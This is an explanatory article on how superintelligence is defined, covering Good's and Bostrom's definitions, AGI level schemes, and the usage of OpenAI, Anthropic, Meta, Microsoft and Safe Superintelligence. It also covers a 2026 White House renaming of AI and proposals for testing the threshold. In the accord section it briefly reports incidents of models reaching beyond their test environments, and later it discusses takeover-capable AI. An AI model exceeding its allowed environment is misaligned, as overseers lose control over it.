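# Superintelligence as a capability threshold, and how to judge which AI lab will reach it first

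## What does "superintelligence" mean, and where does the word come from?

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, such as proving a theorem or negotiating a contract. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg have both predicted that it will arrive in the coming years. Such predictions treat superintelligence as a threshold that some company will cross on some date, but definitions of that threshold differ widely. They range from outperforming every individual person to outperforming tens of thousands of experts who work together for ten years.

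### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) traces it to the mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that people ought to feel "greatly humbled" even if they kept the power to switch it off. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a passage the philosopher David Chalmers quotes at the start of *The Singularity* (2010). Good expected such a machine to design better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.

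Good begins the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which still seems plausible, but he was wrong to expect it by 2000. Academics mostly ignored the article. According to Chalmers, the discussion continued in internet forums, popular books and privately organized workshops.

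The current sense of the word comes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom's fields ranged from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. The intellect could run on a digital computer or cultured brain tissue, and it did not have to be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, he did not regard them as intellects. They are also worse than a single brain at many things; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

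Bostrom's wording has changed since 1998. In a 2009 essay on the website Edge, he wrote that a superintelligence "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". Later papers tend to quote his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest"; the online study notes of the *Superintelligence Reading Group* reproduce this version. It compares the system with humans in general rather than with the best human brains. A system that far outdid ordinary people but only matched a Nobel laureate in her own subject could therefore arguably meet the 2014 definition, but it would fail the 1998 one.

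The book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. The wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, has a short entry summarizing each: Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence* and Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*.

- A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed it would get through a year of thinking in about nine hours.
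- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing system. Bostrom's illustration is an Earth so populous that 700,000 scientists of the rank of Newton or Einstein live on it at once.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, roughly as a person can follow a proof that a chimpanzee would never follow, however long it had.

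Not everyone would count all three forms as superintelligence. Chalmers stipulates that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence, so by his definition a very fast ordinary mind is not superintelligent. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view of the hacking software it presents, saying that an agent that matches experts at 3,600 times their speed still reasons only as well as they do. The collective form is in tension with Bostrom's earlier refusal to count companies. Whether collectives count matters for AI because a developer can run millions of copies of one model in parallel. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI lab Google DeepMind, allows that a single superintelligence may consist of such a group.

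### Narrow systems, AGI and superintelligence

Computers have outdone people at arithmetic for decades, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes, but nobody considers a calculator superintelligent. The best-known modern example of a computer outdoing people at one task is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes how one neural network proposed the next move and a second predicted the winner, while a search procedure looked ahead. The developers first gave the program thousands of expert games to study, then had it play thousands more against versions of itself. In Seoul in March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo could not play chess, and researchers call such a system narrow, meaning that it is superhuman in one domain and useless outside it.

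Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, usually refers to breadth of ability. In this account it means AI roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wrote of systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001.

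*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems separately by performance and breadth. It defines five levels of performance: "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "Competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "Expert" (the 90th percentile), "Virtuoso" (the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). Breadth is either narrow or general. Superintelligence is both superhuman and general. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is superhuman but narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only "Emerging".

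Researchers have labelled even AlphaGo inconsistently. Morris and colleagues rate it "Virtuoso", one level below "Superhuman", whereas Genewein and colleagues call it superhuman in its domain. Both papers came from the same laboratory, and Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both. Agreement about "virtually all domains" will be harder to reach than agreement about a board game with a final score.

Current general-purpose models do not fit neatly into either category. Genewein and colleagues list things AI had done by mid-2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They consider today's models superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to count as AGI. The first AGI will therefore be far better than people at many tasks when it arrives, and its uneven abilities will make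 it easy to mistake for a superintelligence.

Sources set different thresholds for superintelligence. In its chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the essay *Keep the Future Human*, which opposes building either, uses "full" AGI for a system at or above the level of top human experts on essentially all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence for anything beyond that. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) requires only that a superintelligence surpass humans in virtually all domains. A system slightly better than the best specialist in every field would be a superintelligence under the second definition but only AGI under the first.

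### What every definition leaves open

Any general definition needs a comparison group, a set of tasks and a margin. The main ones fill these places as follows.

| Definition | Compared with whom | On which tasks | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, as Chalmers quotes him | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much" |
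| Bostrom's 2014 book | Humans, unspecified | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" |
| Chalmers, 2010 | The most intelligent human | Intelligence in general | As far as that human is beyond a mouse |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Every individual human | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any margin |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | Virtually all domains of human activity | Reliably better, and perhaps ten times faster |

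How hard it is for a machine to outperform humans depends mostly on which people it is compared with. For AGI, Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, who take the same tests under the same conditions as the machine. Morris and colleagues take their percentiles only from adults who already have the skill in question, which sets a much higher bar. The comparison also depends on the tools people can use. A mathematician can do more with a computer than with a pencil, and more still with an AI assistant, so the human standard rises as technology improves. Genewein and colleagues point out the absurd result that people could always match a superintelligence by building one and asking it. To rule this out, they set the human standard as tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

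The definition depends heavily on the phrases "virtually all" and "of interest". Morris and colleagues leave out physical work because they think a system can be general without a body. They don't say what share of tasks a system must pass, but they expect it to be very high and less than 100%, since individual people are inconsistent too and are still considered generally intelligent. A company may therefore call its model superintelligent even if it fails at a handful of things that children can do, and a critic may disagree, without either misreading the definition.

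The margin is the vaguest part. Chalmers's mouse comparison conveys a very large gap, but nobody has a scale for measuring the same distance above a human being, and he acknowledges that his argument assumes intelligence can be compared between systems. The chapter from Keep the Future Human questions whether there is even a "human level" to start from, because people differ enormously at any given task and abilities that go together in a person need not do so in a machine. Genewein and colleagues start from a theoretical score, an agent's average performance over every computable task, with more weight on the simpler ones. That score rises continuously, with no natural point at which superintelligence begins, so somebody has to choose one.

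All the definitions in the table describe what a system can do. Other definitions describe its effect on the world, and the clearest examples concern AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is still a capability, but one defined in economic terms. According to Keep the Future Human, leaked documents reportedly showed that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft went further and defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue. Revenue is easy to measure, but it arrives late and depends on much besides ability. Morris and colleagues object that law or public opinion may keep a capable system from earning anything. A cheap and popular product may also earn a fortune without being especially capable. Developers can test capabilities before release, provided that people agree on the test.

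### How current models are made, and who makes them

The systems in contention today are built around a model, which is a neural network. The network is a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training means adjusting these numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text and has it repeatedly predict what comes next, with a small correction to the numbers after each error. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, but at this point it only continues text and does not reliably follow instructions.

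Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards it for success, such as a program that passes its tests or a correct mathematical answer, then adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. AlphaGo improved the same way by playing against itself. According to Scientific American, its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games and still overtook the versions that had beaten the best human players. The method works best when a computer can check the result, which is one likely reason models are further ahead in mathematics and programming than in work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

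Both stages use compute, the amount of calculation available for training or running models. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result roughly threefold a year. Multiplied together, these increase *effective* compute about 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten. At tenfold a year, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in a decade. They stress that each estimate is uncertain, and that nobody knows how much a tenfold increase would improve a model's abilities.

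Researchers test a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Burnell and colleagues want the questions kept private, since a model trained on the answers may only be repeating them, and they want varied formats, because the way a question is presented can raise or lower a score. They also argue for testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, rather than the bare model. The drawback is that the same model can look more or less intelligent depending on the software around it.

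A frontier lab is a developer whose models are among the most capable. Labs train and test models before releasing them, and sometimes keep them for their own use. These internal models may be more capable than any the public can use, so the first superintelligence could exist for some time before outsiders could examine it.

As of December 2026, the main American contenders are, in alphabetical order, Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose Google DeepMind lab makes Gemini; Meta; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The main Chinese contenders include Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and Moonshot, which makes Kimi.

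## What do AI developers and governments mean by it today?

The companies trying to build superintelligence have published few formal definitions of it. Their explanations of the term are scattered across essays by chief executives, policy papers, a podcast interview and a call with investors. The US government has made "super intelligence" its official name for all AI, including software that recommends films.

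### OpenAI

OpenAI's usage has shifted several times. In May 2023 co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published "Governance of superintelligence", which used the word for future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Exceeding an expert's skill and matching a corporation's output are very different standards, and Bostrom had refused in 1998 to count a corporation as an intellect.

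In January 2025 Altman wrote in a blog post, "Reflections", that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was turning towards "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He wrote that superintelligent tools would speed up scientific discovery far beyond what people could manage alone, but did not explain what the true sense was. That June, in "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that ChatGPT was in some sense already more powerful than any human who had ever lived, since hundreds of millions of people relied on it. He also wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, so he evidently does not think that ChatGPT's kind of power is enough to qualify.

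OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) warns that the risks of superintelligent systems are potentially catastrophic and that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control them, but it gives no test for recognizing one. The closest it comes to a scale is the length of the tasks that AI can do. OpenAI wrote that in a few years AI had gone from software tasks that take a person seconds to tasks that take more than an hour. It expected AI to do tasks of days or weeks soon, and said it did not know how to think about systems that could do centuries of human work. It did not say where on this scale superintelligence begins. Elsewhere, the document uses the word for a scenario in which AI develops and spreads at a speed humanity has never seen. A very capable system that the world adopted slowly would not fit that scenario.

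At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said a superintelligence would at some point run a major company better than any executive, himself included, and do better research than the best scientists. He also said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them. The first statement compares a system with the best individuals at a particular job, but the second compares the total capacity of all machines with that of all people, so enough copies of a mediocre model might satisfy it.

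OpenAI gave its most exact definition of superintelligence in an April 2026 policy report: AI systems that outperform the smartest people even when those people have AI help. The last condition makes the standard much harder to meet. A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, but for some years afterwards a good player working with a program could beat a program playing alone, because the player noticed things the program missed. By OpenAI's standard, chess programs surpassed people only when a human partner could no longer improve their play.

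The wording doesn't specify which AI the people may use. If they can use the system being tested, the question becomes whether a person can improve on it at all. The test is easier for the system to pass if they have only last year's model. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided the problem by limiting the humans to technology available in 2010.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers other terms. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" he complained that "AGI" was imprecise and carried science-fiction baggage, and he wrote "powerful AI" instead. His description is far more detailed than any of OpenAI's. Powerful AI would have these properties:

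- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, such as text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finishes them by itself, asking for clarification when necessary, as a good employee would.
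- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, and it works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In Bostrom's terms, such a country is both a speed superintelligence and a collective one. It is less clear how far each member exceeds the best people in quality, because Amodei didn't specify how much "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" it would be, and his "most relevant fields" is weaker than Bostrom's "virtually all domains". Amodei also expected that no amount of intelligence would quickly remove some limits, such as the time cells take to grow and the years needed for clinical trials.

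Anthropic has kept the term "powerful AI" in later documents. In March 2025 it told the White House science office that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei repeated the definition, then asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, who could take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. "Much more capable than any" is a higher bar than the one he set in 2024 and comes close to Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, but Amodei still called it powerful AI. Searching Anthropic's documents only for "superintelligence" will therefore miss most of what the company has written about the subject.

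### Meta, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence

On a call with investors on July 30, 2025, Meta's Zuckerberg defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", and said it was in sight. Taken literally, this is the strictest requirement any lab has set for the range of tasks, because a single failing would disqualify a system. Bostrom and Google DeepMind both allow exceptions with the phrase "virtually all".

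On the same day, Zuckerberg published a letter, "Personal Superintelligence", that reads quite differently. It describes an assistant that knows its user deeply, perhaps sees and hears what the user does through a pair of glasses, and helps with the user's own goals, such as making things or being a better friend. Zuckerberg contrasted this with directing superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work, an aim he attributed to others in the industry. "Personal" thus refers to who would direct the technology and who would benefit. It doesn't raise the level of capability required, and an assistant well short of superhuman could do much of what the letter describes.

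Microsoft has long invested in OpenAI, and the contract between them refers to AGI, but Microsoft also builds its own models. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its superintelligence team, described the team's aim in a November 2025 essay, "Towards Humanist Superintelligence". He defined humanist superintelligence as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. Such systems would stay within limits, concentrate on particular problems and tend to be specific to one domain. He explicitly rejected an unbounded entity with a high degree of autonomy. His usage differs greatly from the older meaning, since every earlier definition from Good onwards requires breadth.

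Suleyman's examples include "medical superintelligence". Earlier in 2025, Microsoft researchers had tested an AI system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It correctly diagnosed about 85% of them, against about 20% for a group of practicing doctors. But the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools, which few would do with a hard case. The comparison therefore would not meet OpenAI's April 2026 standard, which would have let the doctors use AI.

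Safe Superintelligence is a start-up that Sutskever founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, after he left OpenAI. Its founding announcement named safe superintelligence as its only goal and product but did not define the term. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever described a system that could learn to do any job, and objected to the idea of a finished mind that already knows how to do every job. He compared the system to a superintelligent 15-year-old, a very eager student who does not yet know much. It would learn on the job, as a new employee does. Patel pointed out that many copies could learn different jobs and then pool what they had learned, which human employees cannot do.

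### Where two labs could disagree

The table compares these definitions. "Unit" means the thing that has to pass: one model, or many copies that work together.

| Developer and date | Compared with whom | On which tasks | By how much | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2026 | The smartest people, with AI help | Unspecified | Any margin | Unspecified |
| Anthropic ("powerful AI"), October 2024 | A Nobel Prize winner | Most relevant fields, through a computer | "Smarter", and 10 to 100 times faster | Millions of copies, each of which meets the bar |
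| Meta, July 2025 | Humans, unspecified | All ("in every way") | Any margin | Unspecified, but the planned product is one assistant per person |
| Microsoft ("humanist superintelligence"), November 2025 | Unspecified; doctors in the medical example | Tends towards one domain | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Safe Superintelligence (Sutskever), November 2025 | A human learner | Learning any job | Unspecified | One learner, which may have many copies |
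| Google DeepMind (Genewein and colleagues), 2026 | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | Virtually all domains | Reliably better, and perhaps ten times faster | One model or a group |

Suppose a lab builds a model that outperforms Nobel laureates in biology, mathematics and engineering, and runs a million fast copies of it. A laureate working with the model still gets better results than the model alone. This would be powerful AI by Amodei's 2024 description if it also had the other properties on his list. OpenAI could say the model falls short because the best people with AI help are still ahead. Google DeepMind's researchers would ask whether the million copies together could outperform an organization of tens of thousands of experts. If the model were also bad at comforting the bereaved, it would not meet Zuckerberg's "in every way" standard, though Meta could still sell it as a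 personal superintelligence.

The definitions also differ on how to classify a hypothetical diagnostic program that outperformed every doctor but could not write a contract. Microsoft could call it a medical superintelligence, while Morris and colleagues would group it with AlphaFold as a superhuman but narrow system.

Sutskever would count his learner as superintelligent on the day its training ends, even though it may then know less about accountancy than an accountant and less about surgery than a surgeon, and so would fail any test of present skill. A rival lab that measures what a system can already do would date the crossing to months or years later, after the learner's copies had learned their jobs. By then, the rival's own system might already have crossed the threshold by that measure.

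In each of these cases, one lab could announce that it had reached superintelligence and another could deny it, with both applying their own definitions correctly. The definitions also suit Meta's and Microsoft's businesses, so neither company has much reason to adopt the other's. Meta talks about a personal assistant and earns most of its money by showing advertisements to billions of individual users, while Microsoft talks about specialized tools and sells software to hospitals and other organizations.

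### The White House renames AI

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). He had proposed the name at the United Nations General Assembly the week before, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and the first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc notes that the order cites no other consultation. The White House argues in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking.

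The order sets no capability test. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that SI takes the definition US law already gives AI: a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This definition doesn't compare the system with a person. It covers spam filters and programs that predict next month's electricity demand.

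The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to draft a definition of SI for Congress. He could propose changes to the existing legal definition of AI, which could in principle include a threshold, but the order does not ask for one, according to Wiley's summary. The firm expects the draft to build on Kratsios's September speech to the UN Security Council, which covered economic growth, scientific discovery, national competitiveness and the testing of models.

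For now, the change mostly affects paperwork. Agencies have to use the new term in letters, public statements, websites and reports, as far as the law allows, while existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old one. By the next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary standards for AI, had put the new heading on its main web page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), above a link to its "AI Risk Management Framework". Wiley warns of complications if federal vocabulary diverges from that of state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programs.

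### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump signed a second document that day, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with six technology executives. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence are not on the list.

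Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control. First, they should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), including any risk that a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor should check them too. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Mascellino links the accord's language about hacking to a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments.

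Under the accord, companies are to monitor capabilities, but neither Mascellino nor Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a score or level that makes a model a "super intelligence" or triggers an extra duty. The controls are for frontier models in general, and the accord's title uses the administration's new word for AI. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu reports that Amodei told journalists it was only "a start". The accord is therefore not evidence that its signatories believe they have built superintelligence, or that they agree on what it is.

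Other politicians in Washington use the word much more specifically. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. Under its definition, a system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

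The first part of this definition sets a lower bar than any of the labs' general definitions. "Match" covers what most researchers call AGI, and "a broad range" is much less than "virtually all". A prosecutor could reasonably argue that models on sale in 2026 already meet it. The second part is about danger and does not require general ability. If Congress passed the bill and the executive order remained in force, federal agencies would have to call every lawful AI system a "super intelligence" while enforcing a ban on "artificial superintelligence".

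### The dispute over dilution

Complaints about the new official name began before Trump signed the order. On September 23, Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) described it as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) objected the same day that the term already refers to hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Lawler's *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (2026) describes the label as part of an effort by the president and technology executives to change how people talk about AI, in which case it was not chosen for precision.

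People who worry about AI risk had been making a similar complaint about the companies. Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, before it had anything that met Zuckerberg's own definition, and Microsoft formed a superintelligence team a few months later. In online discussions among AI safety researchers, some objected that people were starting to use the word for systems that excel at certain programming tasks but lose track of what they are doing in a long project.

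One response is to use "overwhelming superintelligence" instead of "superintelligence" for the stronger idea, meaning AI that is far smarter than humanity as a whole and could out-plan everyone at once. Supporters of this term think such a system would probably kill everyone unless its developers got its goals almost exactly right. They are less afraid of a "moderate" superintelligence, which is smarter than any individual, because they think people could build one and survive, although running a great many of them would bring other dangers. They expect researchers to spend the next few years studying moderate systems and to call them "superintelligence", so anyone who insists on the strong meaning would have to keep correcting people. They think a clumsy phrase is safer because people won't be tempted to use it casually. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy set a precedent when it adopted "transformative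 AI" for AI powerful enough to change society radically.

Defenders of the older meaning see no good reason to give it up. They argue that Bostrom's definition is well known and already excludes a system that is better than most people at only some tasks. Until recently, hardly anybody used the word for such a system, and nobody called the chess computer Deep Blue a superintelligence. Even some who favor a new term concede that the old meaning is the natural one, since Superman is far stronger than the strongest man. Writers who need finer distinctions can add a word such as "hyperintelligence" for the top of the scale without redefining "superintelligence". Some defenders also object on principle to letting marketing and social media arguments decide the vocabulary of serious research.

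The defenders are right about the history, but a definition from a philosopher's book is unlikely to prevail when Meta and the US government use the word so widely. "Overwhelming" has its own problems. "Overwhelmingly" is no easier to measure than Bostrom's "greatly", and whether an AI can overwhelm people depends on their defenses as well as its intelligence. Conquerors have taken over large parts of the world while being only a little cleverer than their opponents, and only in some respects. An AI could likewise be dangerous without being a superintelligence by anyone's definition. For that reason one participant suggested "takeover-capable AI", which names the danger directly and is close to the second half of Sanders and Casar's definition. But the term doesn't help to decide whether a lab has reached superintelligence, because it refers to a different threshold.

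## Can the definition be made precise enough to test?

To test a definition of superintelligence, somebody has to replace words such as "greatly" and "virtually all" with a list of tasks, a group of people, a scoring method and a pass mark. Six published proposals do at least part of this, but nobody has run any of them in full as a test for superintelligence. Some would cost far too much, one is mathematically impossible to calculate, and others depend on tasks that nobody has written yet.

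### A research field working for ten years

Genewein and colleagues set the most demanding human standard. The system, which might finish in one year, has to beat tens of thousands of experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010. They chose the size of the group to match an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. The group can include anyone alive, and if a lone genius or a team of fifty would do better than the full group, the system has to beat that person or team instead.

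One run with 20,000 experts would take 200,000 person-years. At $100,000 per expert per year, it would cost $20 billion for a single task, and the definition covers virtually all tasks. The test would also need experts who have forgotten everything they learned after 2010, and no amount of money could provide them.

A tester could use history as a partial substitute. If an AI system takes weeks to solve a problem that occupied a research community for decades, that community has already served as the comparison group. The proof about the equations of fluid flow, which Genewein and colleagues list among AI's achievements, comes close to such a case. But this method is fair only for problems that people failed to solve, because the answers they did find are probably in the system's training data. Also, few other fields have results as easy to check as those of mathematics.

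Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. This resembles OpenAI's April 2026 definition and would be far easier to test, because the tester only has to give the system the same tasks with and without human partners. Genewein and colleagues rejected it partly because the bar could be much higher, since people might still improve an AI's results long after it had overtaken a whole research field. They also thought it could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could add nothing to the thinking, somebody would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

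A tie between the two arrangements would also be hard to interpret, because people who are rushed or have never used the system may add nothing even to a mediocre one.

### An average over every possible task

The theoretical score from which Genewein and colleagues start is called the Legg-Hutter score, after two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who published it in 2007. Its formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

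- π (pi) is the agent, meaning the system under test.
- μ (mu) is one environment, which consists of a situation, the rules by which it changes, and the reward for each outcome. A game of chess is one example.
- E is the set of all computable environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
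- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

A toy example with two environments shows how strongly the weights favor simple tasks. If the shortest program is 10 bits long for one environment and 20 bits long for the other, their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. An agent that earns 0.6 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one scores about 0.00059, while an agent that earns 0.5 in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the complex one scores about 0.00049.

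Tasks that people care about, such as running a hospital, would need enormously long programs, so each would count for almost nothing. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure of how useful a system is in ours. They suggest limiting the set to tasks of current and future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the theory's guarantees, and someone would have to choose the tasks.

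Nobody can calculate the score exactly, mainly because of K. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. The value of K also depends on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this because a translator between any two languages has a fixed length, but Genewein and colleagues concede that it may matter in practice.

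They therefore use the score only as a guide. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. They need only a significant gap in score between AGI and superintelligence, and do not give a score for either.

Even as a guide, the score is hard to apply to a finished model. AIXI is a method of learning, so Genewein and colleagues say it should be compared with a model's architecture and training method, judged by the reward earned over a whole lifetime. This approach suits Sutskever's eager 15-year-old, who knows little on the first day, better than it suits a benchmark that tests a model after training.

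### Percentiles of skilled people

Morris and colleagues' levels are easier to apply because they compare a system with real people. Even at the top level, the system only has to outperform each individual by a small margin and doesn't have to outperform a team. Genewein and colleagues use the "Competent" level as their definition of AGI.

A tester could check the lower levels with ordinary sampling. For example, a few dozen practicing translators would give a reasonable estimate of the median translator's skill. The 99th percentile is harder to estimate, because a random sample of 100 translators has a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1%. The tester would need about 300 to be 95% sure of including at least one, and a new sample for every skill.

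No sample can show that a system is better than everyone, because the best person may not be in it. Chess ratings identify the strongest players, but nobody keeps a world ranking of contract negotiators or primary school teachers. The tester would have to rely on prizes and reputation to find the best people, then persuade them to take part. The scheme therefore works best at the median and gets less reliable as the comparison moves up to the level that defines superintelligence.

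### Milestones from coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, needed definitions to predict dates. Its April 2025 scenario, AI 2027, describes AI taking over programming at an AI company, then research, then everything else. The first stage was a "superhuman coder", which, according to the scenario's *Timelines Forecast*, had to do the coding work of AI research at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. The final stage was superintelligence, which the *Takeoff Forecast* defined as a system "vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task".

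The group revised the sequence in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has these milestones:

- An *Automated Coder* could replace all the human coders on an AI project. With 5% of the project's compute, it would get as much done as the human coders would without any AI.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* can also choose and interpret experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of people as good as the project's best researcher. It gets 1% of the compute for this.
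- A *Superintelligent AI Researcher* is twice as far above the best researcher as the best researcher is above the median one.
- A *Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI compute.
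- An *artificial superintelligence* could do those jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional.

The stated budgets are an improvement because most other definitions set no limit on compute or preparation time, so a system could qualify even if it took a whole data center to do one accountant's job. A lab could also test the coding milestone by taking its human programmers off a project for a month, though this would be expensive and the lab would still have to estimate how fast the programmers would have worked without AI.

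The difficult part is "twice as far". The AI Futures Project measures distance in standard deviations, a unit of spread around the average. Suppose abilities follow a bell curve and the best researcher at a company is one in a thousand. That person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so a Superintelligent AI Researcher must be another 6.2 above that, at 9.3. Only about one person in 10^20 would be that good, which is roughly a billion times the number of people who have ever lived. Nobody has observed a researcher at 8 or 9.3, so nobody knows what a researcher at 9.3 could do that one at 8 could not.

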